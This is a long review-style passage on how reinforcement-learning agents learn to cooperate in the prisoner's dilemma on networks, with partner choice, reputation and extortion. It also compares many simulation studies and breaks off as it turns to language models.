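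Keeping the same two neighbours made learners cooperate more when the benefit of cooperation was six times the cost, but not when it was only twice the cost. Ezaki and Masuda then tested four numbers of neighbours and many aspiration levels and error rates. Fixed neighbours increased cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio was large relative to the number of neighbours, as Rand and colleagues had found in experiments with people.

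The payoffs in the main example show how this can happen. The aspiration level is 1, the cost is 1, and each learner receives its average payoff per neighbour:

| Learner's move | Benefit | No neighbour cooperates | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Defect | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At a benefit of 6, a cooperator is satisfied as long as one neighbour cooperates, so two cooperators who remain neighbours encourage each other to continue, but reshuffling separates them. At a benefit of 2, the payoff from full cooperation only equals the aspiration level, so no outcome makes a learner more likely to cooperate again. A lower aspiration level would change that, but the broader simulations still showed little advantage from fixed neighbours at this benefit-to-cost ratio.

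In the conditions where fixed places helped, cooperators tended to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors did. So this kind of learning can produce clusters of cooperators, whereas neither Sheng and colleagues nor Ku and colleagues saw obvious clusters among their Q-learners. The learning rules and timescales differ. Ezaki and Masuda start with an 80% intended chance of cooperation and look at the first 25 to 50 rounds. The Q-learning simulations run for two million rounds, and clusters that form early might not last that long.

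Runs this short are more useful for comparison with people than for predicting how software agents that keep learning will behave. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) used an earlier model of the same general type, with a benefit three times the cost, and also matched the cooperation levels in experiments.

### Playing with some agents and learning from others

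In these models, an agent usually learns from the payoffs it gets with its own neighbours, but in some models it plays with one set of agents and learns from another. According to Zheng and colleagues, Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) found in *Spatial reciprocity under reinforcement learning mechanism* that the network supported cooperation only when agents played and learned in overlapping local neighbourhoods.

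The result is different for agents that learn by imitation. In *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, Wu and Wang (2007) kept the links along which agents played fixed and added links along which they could copy strategies. Cooperation changed substantially and was highest at an intermediate number of learning links. An imitator can benefit from seeing a successful strategy used by agents it doesn't play with, but a reinforcement learner has to learn how its own moves affect its later payoffs, and information from elsewhere may obscure that connection.

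The same problem may affect the two main network studies, because the agents a learner influences may only partly overlap with those it learns from. In Son and colleagues' model, an agent that defects against one neighbour may face retaliation from another. If the links in Ku and colleagues' model are one-way, an agent can respond to neighbours that never see its response.

### Empty sites and movement

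If learners cooperate more when they have fewer neighbours, they should also cooperate more on a partly empty lattice. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) simulated such lattices in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, using Q-learners that see only their own last move. Cooperation rose steadily as the share of occupied sites fell.

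However, much of this rise comes from agents that have no one to cooperate with. An agent with no neighbours earns nothing from either move, so it chooses at random and cooperates half the time. About 66% of agents have no neighbours when 10% of sites are occupied, compared with 6% when half are occupied, so isolation explains much less of the cooperation at the higher occupancy. Counting only moves on links between agents would measure cooperation better.

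The payoffs also make this a weak dilemma, in which a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, no worse than if both had defected. This helps explain why some cooperation survived even at high temptation. An agent surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating, so it has little reason to learn to defect. With the payoffs Sheng and colleagues used, cooperating would lose it r per neighbour.

Mangold and colleagues then gave the agents a third option, to try to move to an empty neighbouring site. This lowered cooperation, though only within a narrow range. Cooperation was lowest when attempts to move usually failed, either because the lattice was nearly full or because the experimenters had set a low chance of success. Agents that know nothing about their surroundings can't use movement to find cooperators.

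In their next model, learners chose between moving and copying the action of the neighbour with the highest payoff. Cooperation disappeared under almost all conditions. The main exception occurred when agents moved slowly and occupied about 59% of sites, near the density at which occupied sites first connect across the whole lattice. In that case, copying agents formed clusters of cooperators, and most of the moving agents were defectors.

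Adding a third option, to stay put and keep the same move, let cooperation survive in conditions where it had vanished. Agents that chose this option formed a barrier around the copying agents, which then saw fewer successful defectors to copy. This resembles network reciprocity in imitation models, and it arises because the learners can now choose to imitate. The result doesn't show that learners who choose only between cooperation and defection would form such clusters.

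### When more neighbours help

*Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2024) describes the clearest exception to the rule that learners do better with few neighbours. In its model, a hundred agents, each with between 2 and 40 neighbours, learn whether to play tit-for-tat or always defect. Some games are repeated and others last a single round, in which tit-for-tat cooperates. An agent can give up some of its payoff to find out which kind of game it is in, or choose without knowing.

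The benefit of cooperating was four times the cost. As repeated games became more common, agents that hadn't checked whether a game was repeated switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. The switch came sooner when agents had more neighbours, and with only two neighbours it came when more than half of the games were repeated. Having more neighbours delayed the switch in the imitation model that Mastrandrea and colleagues adapted. They found similar results on random, small-world and scale-free networks, so the number of links mattered more than their arrangement.

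Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal to future work, but their learning rule may explain it. After each round, an agent compares the average payoff from its cooperative choices with the average from its defections, then raises or lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.1 to favour the choice with the higher average. It can make this comparison only if it tried both in that round. An agent that cooperates 10% of the time tries both in 18% of rounds with two neighbours, 88% with twenty and 99% with forty.

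The incentive to cooperate doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. If half of an agent's partners cooperate and it doesn't know which kind of game it is playing, cooperating earns more on average once over 40% of games are repeated. But with more neighbours, the agent gets more chances to discover that cooperating earns more, and a less noisy comparison each time.

Noise has the opposite effect in the model of Geng and colleagues. Their agents play in groups that contribute to a common fund, which multiplies the contributions and shares out the returns. Defection can reduce the multiplier, from 2.8 to 1.2 in their example. The agents initially prefer to defect, but they learn to cooperate sooner on sparser networks, where they play fewer games between updates and so have noisier estimates. As in the stag hunt, noise helps them leave a bad but stable state. The agents of Mastrandrea and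 colleagues start with random strategies, so many of them need accurate comparisons more than they need noise to move them out of such a state.

Geng and colleagues also show that group size affects the incentive to cooperate, not just the speed of learning. With their example multipliers and a discount factor of 0.999, full cooperation is stable only in groups of at most four. In a larger group, each agent has less influence on whether the fund stays productive. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reports more cooperation in smaller groups. In its mixed populations, learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak and increased cooperation when the dilemma was strong.

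### Explaining the disagreement

| Study | What an agent learns | What it sees | Effect of more neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | A response to one opponent | The opponent's last move | Less cooperation |
| Ku and colleagues | One move against everyone | How many neighbours cooperated | More cooperation up to three or four, then less |
| Ezaki and Masuda | How often to cooperate | Its own payoff | Less benefit from fixed neighbours |
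| Mastrandrea and colleagues | Tit-for-tat or constant defection | The kind of game, if it pays to find out | More cooperation |

Son and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Mastrandrea and colleagues. What the agents have to learn explains this better than the payoffs do, since the benefit-to-cost ratios are similar, at 5 and 4. In the model of Mastrandrea and colleagues, agents can choose reciprocity as a complete strategy, and every link is a separate game, so an additional neighbour gives an agent more information about the same choice. In the other studies, agents have to build reciprocity from single moves, and an additional neighbour makes it harder for an agent to see how its own move affects what the others do next.

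A dense network weakens a learner's incentive to cooperate with copying tit-for-tat players, but not with per-neighbour players, who respond to each neighbour separately.

What the agents see may also change the results on a single network. Lattices containing only learners reached a cooperation level of 0.29 in the study by Sheng and colleagues but 0.47 in the study by Zhao and colleagues. One possible reason is that the learners in Zhao's study had six states to learn instead of ten, which would fit the explanation of Ku and colleagues.

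More information can also help learners cooperate. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), learners on a lattice saw their neighbours' payoffs as well as their moves, and cooperation rose significantly. At some strengths of payoff sharing, cooperators and defectors settled into a chessboard pattern, unlike the clusters that protect cooperators in imitation models.

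## What changes when agents can choose partners or see reputations?

On a fixed network, a reciprocator can respond to a defector only by defecting, which under copying tit-for-tat also punishes neighbours who cooperated. If agents can cut links and form new ones, a reciprocator can leave the defector and keep cooperating with everyone else. Under this rule, which researchers call out-for-tat, an agent stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a 1992 study by Vanberg and Congleton in which a version of the rule did better than tit-for-tat in tournaments like Axelrod's.

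### When leaving hurts a defector

Leaving punishes a defector only if the defector has trouble finding someone else. Suppose a learner's partner cooperates until the learner defects, and then leaves for good. The learner now earns nothing until it finds a new partner who is willing to cooperate with a stranger, which happens with probability s in each round. A learner that always cooperates earns b − c per round. One that always defects earns b from each new partner, or b[1 − γ(1 − s)] per round after allowing for waiting and discounting. Cooperating therefore pays if

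c/b < γ(1 − s).

This calculation is new, but it gives the same condition as for generous tit-for-tat, with s replacing the probability of forgiveness. At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the learner should defect if s is above about 0.90. If a new partner is always available, out-for-tat gives the learner no reason to cooperate, whereas plain tit-for-tat gives it a strong one. The incentive can return if agents know which strangers have defected, because they may refuse to play with them.

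Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study a case where replacements are always available and nobody retaliates. Each agent cooperates with some probability, whatever its partner does, and slowly adjusts that probability to earn more. If pairs always stay together or always split up, everyone ends up defecting. Under out-for-tat, an agent that cooperates gets to keep a partner who has just cooperated, and such a partner probably cooperates more often than a random stranger. With two rounds per episode, cooperation starts to rise if

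b × variance > 2c,

where the variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating. If they are all alike, a new partner is as good as the old one and leaving changes nothing.

The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so b must be more than 8c. (Russell and colleagues state a looser bound, 4c.) Longer episodes relax the condition. At r = 0.1, where b is 11c, the variance must be above 0.18. If five agents always cooperate and ninety-five cooperate half the time, the variance is only 0.012, so a small minority can't create enough variance by itself.

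The reverse rule, under which pairs stay together only if both defect, gives the same incentive over two rounds. A defector risks staying paired with another defector, while a cooperator always gets a new partner. In simulations with 1,000 agents, both rules split the population into a group that nearly always cooperated and a group that nearly always defected. When all the agents initially cooperated half the time, a cooperative group formed only at higher learning rates, because noisier updates made the agents differ.

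### Learners that choose their partners

Agents that can also retaliate do better. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each Q-learner picks a partner every round after seeing everyone's last move. Agents can't refuse when picked, so defectors always get some games, but popular agents play more. The benefit of cooperating is three times the cost, equivalent to r = 0.5.

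With random pairs, the learners soon defected and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through four phases:

1. They learned to defect, because they were still choosing partners badly.
2. From about episode 2,500, they learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more and more agents answered defection with defection, and exploitation became less profitable.
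4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

So the reciprocators here emerged through learning instead of being a fixed background. In the third phase, though, unconditional cooperators earned more than tit-for-tat players. After a tit-for-tat player punished a defector, others saw that its last move was a defection and avoided it. More exploration sped up the phases but left less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the population didn't reach the last phase even in runs twice as long.

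Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, extended this to a network whose links the agents choose. A hundred learners start out all linked to one another. At each step, a random pair either plays a round or reconsiders its link. Either agent can cut a link, but both must agree to form one, and no agent can lose its last link.

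Cooperation stayed below 20% when links never changed, but all agents eventually cooperated if they reconsidered links as often as they played. These agents learned out-for-tat first, between episodes 500 and 7,000, and tit-for-tat mostly after that. Fan and colleagues argue that out-for-tat is easier to learn because its reward comes sooner, and that it protects agents from exploitation while they learn tit-for-tat.

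Cooperation was complete when rewiring was fast, with at least one link decision for every five games. It fell to about 40% at one decision per hundred games, then rose to about 95% at one per thousand. Fan and colleagues attribute this rise to the sparse network that such slow rewiring eventually produces. If they are right, part of the benefit of rewiring comes from having fewer neighbours, which already helped most learners on fixed networks.

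Agents on a lattice can't seek out new partners, but they can refuse to play with their neighbours. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) let 900 deep Q-learners choose which of their four neighbours to play, and a game took place only if both agreed. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The cooperation level fell from 0.987 at T = 1.20 to 0.294 at T = 1.26.

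Memory helped Ren and Zeng's learners cooperate. When T rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds kept cooperating, while cooperation among those that remembered one fell from 0.64 to 0.19. Cooperators also formed clusters, which didn't happen among the Q-learners on Sheng and colleagues' lattice. But the training signal for Ren and Zeng's learners includes both their own payoffs and how well the other move is doing across the whole population, which makes them more like imitators.

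### When knowing the partner's identity does harm

More information about potential partners isn't always better. Son and colleagues, whose experiments on fixed graphs favoured sparse networks, also let 32 learners choose partners freely. The agents saw each candidate's last one, five or ten moves and, in half the settings, a code identifying the candidate. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

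Without the code, mutual cooperation became common no matter how many past moves agents saw. With the code, mutual cooperation fell below 0.3 when agents saw only one past move. When they saw five or ten, it was above 0.5 and no longer clearly different from the level without the code.

Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each side has to learn. A defector that recognises individuals only needs to find one victim and learn to defect against it. Many agents pick a cooperator as their partner, and it has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. Without identities, it can learn one response to any agent that has just defected. Both the network that picked partners and the network that chose moves received the identity code. The code probably reduced cooperation through the network that chose moves, since the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues could tell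 individuals apart when picking partners and still learned to cooperate.

Longer histories also had a drawback. Without identities, cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw one past move, but took about 100,000 to peak when they saw five or ten. A longer record helps defectors tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, whose records contain more defections.

The identity code would probably harm fixed reciprocators less, because they don't have to learn to retaliate. A few learners among them would find no easily exploited players to memorise, unless some reciprocators were very forgiving.

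### Separating leaving from retaliation

In all these populations, agents learn whom to play and how to play at the same time, so it's hard to tell which affects the other. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) reduced the problem to two agents with the payoffs of r = 1. Each agent has one neural network for its moves and another for deciding whether to stay connected. While disconnected, both earn 0. In some conditions, one agent follows a fixed rule for the whole run and the other learns. The table summarises 15 runs per condition, each with 200,000 ten-round episodes.

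| Fixed rule of one agent | No rewiring | Rewiring every second round | Rewiring every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defection | Defection | Defection |
| Always cooperate | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
| Tit-for-tat | Mostly cooperation | Mostly cooperation, but slower | Cooperation, quickly and lastingly |
| Connect to cooperators, disconnect from defectors | Defection | Defection | Defection |

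A learner facing tit-for-tat usually cooperated even when neither agent could leave. The option to leave added little because a defector earns 0 both when its partner defects in return and when it is disconnected, so leaving punishes it no more than tit-for-tat does. Leaving made the most difference when the learner's partner was an unconditional cooperator, which has no other way to punish defection. With rewiring in every round, these cooperators learned to connect 63% of the time to a partner who had just cooperated and 40% of the time to one who had just defected.

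The last row shows that out-for-tat alone did not produce cooperation. The agent following it could still learn whether to cooperate or defect, and it learned to defect. Both agents then defected almost from the start, so neither had a cooperative partner to keep.

Rewiring can also hinder cooperation. When Ueshima and colleagues left the connection decisions random, the two agents were connected only a quarter of the time and hardly cooperated, even if one of them played tit-for-tat. A disconnected learner gets the same payoff from either move, so it can't learn which is better. A learner that needs thousands of rounds to discover cooperation, as those on the lattice did, could lose its partners long before it learns to cooperate.

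A study with only two agents can't show what happens when a defector finds a new partner after being left, which is when leaving should be the weakest sanction. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reports that, in populations of learners, punishment combined with partner choice produced more cooperation than punishment alone.

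### One learner among agents that act on reputation

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a learning minority, with a single learner among nine agents that follow fixed rules. No agent can choose or refuse a partner. In each of 50 rounds, all ten agents form random pairs, so any two meet five or six times per episode on average. A cooperator loses 0.3 and its partner gains 0.5, a ratio less favorable to cooperation than any r up to 1 allows.

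Every agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. The network is used only to share these scores between neighbours. A fixed-rule agent raises a partner's score by 0.25 when the partner cooperates and lowers it by 0.25 when the partner defects. It also adds the average of the changes its neighbours just made from their own games. The learner, called COOPER, has to learn from its payoffs how to score others and how to use the scores, although in these tests its training also pulls its scores toward its neighbours' average.

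In the first test, all nine agents play a form of tit-for-tat with a reputation check. They start by cooperating, then copy each partner's last move, but defect if that partner's reputation score is below 0.25. This is close to per-neighbour tit-for-tat. The agents are connected in a small-world network with four neighbours each. COOPER quickly learned to cooperate with them, and both sides earned high payoffs. Four other learning methods tested in its place did worse, including one with no special way of handling reputation.

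This shows that a learner can fit in with tit-for-tat players and keep their cooperation. It doesn't show that the learner raises cooperation among them, because the comparison is with other learners and not with ten tit-for-tat players. Taken literally, the rule lets scores change a tit-for-tat agent's move only from cooperation to defection, so good gossip can't get two of these agents to stop defecting against each other.

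In the second test, the other nine agents defected by default and cooperated only with partners whose score was above 0.5. On their own, they would all have kept defecting, because every score started at 0 and each defection lowered it. Song and colleagues put COOPER at the hub of a ten-agent scale-free network. It learned to cooperate often enough to raise its score above 0.5, the other agents began cooperating with it, and the group's average payoff rose above what the other learning methods achieved.

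Each agent here judges one partner at a time on its record, and a learner can build a good record by itself. The strict threshold reciprocators on the lattice, by contrast, need several cooperating neighbours at once.

Song and colleagues describe a cascade in which COOPER gives good scores to agents that cooperate with it, its many neighbours hear about this, and the agents start cooperating with one another. Under the published rule, fixed-rule agents pass on only changes from their own latest game, so news travels only one link. A hub has an advantage here because it reaches more agents directly, which is a different reason from the one that helps a zealot at a hub of copiers. An agent with only two neighbours also gives the hub's news half the weight it gives to all its neighbours' news.

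The evidence for the last step of the cascade is weaker than for the others. Eight out of nine of a conditional defector's games are against another conditional defector, and at first both defect and give each other bad reports. COOPER's good reports would have to outweigh these. The group's average payoff alone can't show whether the last step happens, because it would also rise if the conditional defectors cooperated only with COOPER. One pair in five includes COOPER, so full cooperation in those pairs would bring the group a fifth of the maximum payoff. The cooperation level in the pairs without COOPER would be a much better measure.

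In a third test, COOPER faced two unconditional cooperators, two conditional defectors and five tit-for-tat agents. It cooperated a lot with the conditional defectors and tit-for-tat agents, and slightly less with the unconditional cooperators. Without gossip, it would do best to defect against the unconditional cooperators every time, but here defecting against one agent lowers its standing with others.

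These tests are very small. The results are averages over six runs, and the tests with fixed-rule agents use only groups of ten. One learner in ten is also twice the share of learners in the example of five among a hundred.

### What gossip adds

Gossip lets what happens between two agents affect how a third one plays. Per-neighbour tit-for-tat doesn't allow this, and copying tit-for-tat spreads moves regardless of who deserves them.

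Gossip also reduces the payoff an agent gives up to build a good reputation. If COOPER had to win over each conditional defector separately, it would need three cooperative moves to raise its score from 0 to above 0.5, and would lose 0.9 in the process. The two or three remaining meetings in the episode would bring 0.2 each if both sides cooperated, so steady cooperation would lose about 0.4 per partner overall. With gossip, some of the credit earned from one agent counts with others, so COOPER can recover its initial losses within 50 rounds.

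When Song and colleagues removed gossip from populations made up entirely of COOPER learners, cooperation fell considerably, most clearly on scale-free networks. When they kept gossip but removed the agents' own experience, cooperation never developed, because nothing tied the scores to anyone's behaviour. They didn't remove gossip from the tests with a single learner.

The benefit also seems fragile in those all-learner populations. On scale-free networks with the same amount of training, the cooperation level was 0.73 with 10 agents, 0.40 with 30 and 0.34 with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to spread through the larger networks. In the ten-agent groups, the level fell to 0.38 when all scores started at 1 instead of 0, and to 0.47 when agents could spread false gossip. Chiva Gil (2026) writes that reputation research with learners still has to relax common assumptions,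 including perfect observability and identical agents.

In fully connected groups, the learners came to lower a partner's score after it cooperated and raise it after it defected, contrary to what an outsider would expect. As a result, two learners would cooperate in one meeting and defect in the next.

### Learner, exit or information?

In populations made up only of learners, being able to choose partners seems to matter most. Agents in both of Son and colleagues' experiments saw an opponent's last move, but on densely linked networks mutual cooperation became common only when agents could also choose their partners. They still need information about the candidates, because without it they would be choosing at random.

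Letting agents leave their partners adds much less to cooperation when fixed tit-for-tat players are present, because those players already punish defection. In the two-agent experiments, rewiring mostly changed how fast the learner came to cooperate.

In Song and colleagues' tests, agents cannot leave their partners, so the gain in cooperation must come from the learner and the reputation information together. The conditional defectors respond to a good record, whoever has it, so an agent programmed always to cooperate might influence them just as well from the hub. COOPER, however, learns that building such a record benefits it. The other learning methods in the same position learned this less well or not at all.

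None of these studies places a few learners among many fixed tit-for-tat players that can also cut links. Among copiers, out-for-tat would probably limit harm more than it would spread cooperation. A learner that settled on defection would lose its neighbours, so it could no longer reduce cooperation across the whole population. But learners that would cooperate after ten thousand rounds usually defect often before then, and the copiers would cut them off too.

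## Do more capable AI agents act as the simple learners do?

Each learner on the lattice keeps a table of twenty numbers, remembers one round and can't tell its neighbours apart. A neural network that remembers a whole match can work out what sort of opponent it faces and change its play before the match ends. This could help it cooperate with reciprocators, but also exploit opponents that handle defection poorly.

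Nearly all the evidence comes from two-player games, so "tit-for-tat" here means the ordinary two-player rule unless stated otherwise. On a network, that corresponds to per-neighbour tit-for-tat.

### Deep learners among random fixed rules

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry a running summary of the match from round to round. Matches last 100 rounds and use the payoffs of r = 1, so a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2.

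A learner plays half its matches against another learner. In the other half, its opponent follows a fixed rule made of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the learner which kind of opponent it is facing.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One, A2C, shifts the learner toward moves that turned out better than expected. In the other, the learner learns to predict how matches continue and chooses moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, and also when the fixed opponents stayed but each learner was told at the start whom it was facing.

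Learners don't learn to cooperate from the fixed opponents the way they do from tit-for-tat players on the lattice. Only about one fixed opponent in ten thousand has all four response probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's. If an opponent's replies depended only on the learner's last move, cooperating with it would be the better choice in about one case in eight. Early in training, the learners often defected against fixed opponents that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

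Playing these opponents trains a learner to adapt, because it meets a different rule every match and has to find out within the match what works. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the neural network's weights stay the same and only its summary of the match changes. Weis and colleagues argue that this ability makes a learner open to extortion, and that extortion between two learners turns into cooperation.

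### How extortion works

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a long prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts. A player using an extortionate strategy gains χ units of long-term payoff for each unit the other player gains, where χ is at least 1, according to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*.

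With the payoffs Weis and colleagues use, a very simple rule does this with χ = 2. The extortioner cooperates 80% of the time after the other player has cooperated, and never after a defection. It then works as follows:

1. If the other player always defects, both earn 0.
2. If the other player always cooperates, it receives 2 in 80% of rounds and pays 1 in every round, so it earns 0.6.
3. A player that learns from its payoffs finds that 0.6 is better than 0, and cooperates.
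4. The extortioner now receives 2 in every round and pays 1 in 80% of them. It earns 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out. A tit-for-tat player copies its opponent's previous move, so the opponent can exploit it at most once more than it exploits the opponent. Over a long match, both players therefore earn the same per round.

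Tit-for-tat also can't learn to settle for 0.6. If the extortioner meets a tit-for-tat player and both start by cooperating, each cooperative move the extortioner fails to return is permanently lost. After about fourteen rounds on average, both players defect forever and the extortioner earns 0. An extortioner that can learn does better by returning all the cooperation it receives.

A learner has no such protection, and in a milder dilemma it can lose nearly all of its payoff. At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a learner still does better by cooperating than by defecting when its partner reciprocates only 11% of its cooperative moves. The learner would earn about 0.02 per round and the extortioner 1.09. A table-based Q-learner is as vulnerable to this as a neural network, although it might take thousands of rounds to start cooperating.

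On a lattice, the copying version of tit-for-tat is less safe than the two-player rule. A player using it copies a given neighbour's move only one time in four, so that neighbour can defect several times in a row and still receive cooperation.

People give in to extortion too, at least in some conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long and people knew that their opponent was a program, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies, which can lead an extortioner that learns to play fairly. Tit-for-tat's refusal to accept 80% works the same way.

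### From extortion to cooperation

To test their explanation, Weis and colleagues first trained a learner only against the random fixed rules, then froze its weights, though it could still adapt within a match. A new learner, trained only against this frozen one, learned to extort it. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with the prediction-based method and about 1.25 with A2C.

When two learners that had both learned extortion were then trained against each other, cooperation rose during each match and from one stage of training to the next.

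The simple extortioner shows why this can happen. If two players each return 80% of the other's cooperation and never forgive a defection, they soon earn nothing. But each now faces a partner whose degree of reciprocity is 0.8, well above the cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5. By the formulas of Wolfe and Plotkin, each earns more by cooperating more. Two players who keep adjusting in this direction push each other away from extortion. (The networks' actual strategies are more complicated than a single percentage.)

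This stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

The explanation also accounts for the two failures. A learner doesn't need to adapt within a match if its opponents don't vary or if it is given its opponent's identity at the start. In either case, its partner can't gain by influencing it. Identity codes also reduced cooperation in the partner-choice experiments of Son and colleagues, though for a different reason.

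Mixing learners with fixed rules helps here, as it does on the lattice, but for a different reason. The lattice learners cooperate because their reciprocating neighbours punish defection. The learners of Weis and colleagues cooperate with each other because each can shape what the other does next. They defect against most of the fixed opponents, whose rules can't change. The experiments compare only two mixtures, half fixed opponents and none, so they can't show how many fixed opponents are needed.

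### Deep learners that reciprocate

An older experiment comes closer to having one learner among many reciprocators. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) looked for a form of tit-for-tat for games in which cooperating takes a long series of actions. They trained two kinds of deep-learning agent together. "Innovators" maximised only their own reward. "Imitators" received an extra reward for matching the innovator's niceness, a measure of how much an agent's recent actions help or harm others. Some imitators used a hand-written measure, and others learned one.

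The two-player game, Coins, resembles the prisoner's dilemma at r = 1. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Innovators paired with an imitator took fewer coins of the other agent's colour than purely selfish pairs did, and total rewards were higher. An earlier method, which first trained separate cooperative and selfish policies and then switched between them, did better still. Eccles and colleagues think its clear-cut responses gave the learner a better signal.

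In the five-player games, one innovator played with four imitators, which reciprocate. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves them to clean a river, which brings no reward by itself. The innovator learned to clean from time to time, and several imitators would join in. In Harvest, apples regrow only if enough other apples remain nearby. Five selfish learners picked all the apples early in each episode, while groups with imitators harvested more sustainably and collected more overall.

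All four imitators match the innovator and not one another, so the innovator is something like a learner at the centre of a star network. An analysis of Cleanup supports this, using a score for how strongly one agent's behaviour helps predict another's. When imitators used the hand-written measure of niceness, the innovator's influence on them scored 0.97, compared with about 0.3 between other pairs. With learned niceness the gap was smaller, 0.35 against about 0.2.

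The innovator's cooperation depended on the imitators staying. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon went back to leaving the cleaning to others. Training the imitators just to copy the innovator's general behaviour didn't work, because they then didn't respond to the innovator within the episode.

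However, as with COOPER, the comparison is with groups of selfish learners, so it doesn't show that the learner raises cooperation above the level the reciprocators would reach without it.

Other researchers built learners that take their partner's learning into account. In the best-known method, LOLA (2018), an agent estimates how its own moves will change the other agent's next learning step. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA's developers were surprised when its agents discovered tit-for-tat by themselves, since agents trained independently had always defected. M-FOS (2022) shapes the other agent's learning without explicitly modeling that agent. Weis and colleagues go further, using agents with no special machinery for influencing others.

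### A rule with a two-round memory

Learning can also produce a better fixed rule. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners that remember two rounds, partly against each other and partly against "mentors" that play well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat. From the resulting tables they extracted a strategy they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It has three main rules:

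- In the second round, cooperate if you cooperated in the first round and the other player defected.
- If both players have defected in each of the last two rounds, cooperate.
- Otherwise, copy the other player's last move.

Two players using this strategy reach full cooperation within two rounds, whatever their first moves. The strategy emerged more often when learners met mentors 75% of the time rather than 25%, which again suggests that fixed partners make reciprocity easier to learn.

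Su and colleagues then added the new strategy to populations whose members imitate players with higher payoffs. They used Axelrod's payoffs, under which full cooperation gives each player 3 points per round. In a population of about 7,000 with fifteen other strategies, the average payoff reached 2.900 without the new strategy and 2.938 with it. In a population of about 50 that lacked generous tit-for-tat, the new strategy raised the average from 1.78 to 2.94. Adding generous tit-for-tat instead raised it only to 2.44.

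In the prisoner's dilemma, the new strategy also took over on lattices and scale-free networks, though more slowly than in a well-mixed population. It dominated when players made errors in 1% of moves and shared first place with generous tit-for-tat when the error rate was 5%.

Zheng and colleagues compare this to the catalytic effect on the lattice. The resemblance is fairly loose, because the strategy no longer learns once it enters the population, and cooperation rises mostly because others adopt it. When Su and colleagues kept everyone's strategy fixed and added the new one to a group of seven, all seven earned more on average. But each match involves only two players, so the seven must have played one another as before, and their whole gain came from matches with the new strategy.

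Among tit-for-tat players who never change their rule, it would do rather little. Following the three rules by hand shows that it reaches full cooperation with a tit-for-tat player only if its first move is C. If it starts with D, the two end up taking turns defecting. If coin tosses decide the first moves, their cooperation level averages 0.75.

Five such agents on the ten-by-ten lattice, with no two adjacent, would therefore raise the population's cooperation level from 0.5 to about 0.525 under per-neighbour tit-for-tat, while five unconditional cooperators would raise it to 0.55. The new strategy is excellent at restoring cooperation with another agent that uses it, but a deadlocked tit-for-tat player needs a partner that keeps cooperating.

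### Language models against fixed strategies

Unlike the simple learners, language models usually play these games with fixed weights. The researcher describes the rules and past rounds in text, and the model responds with its next move.

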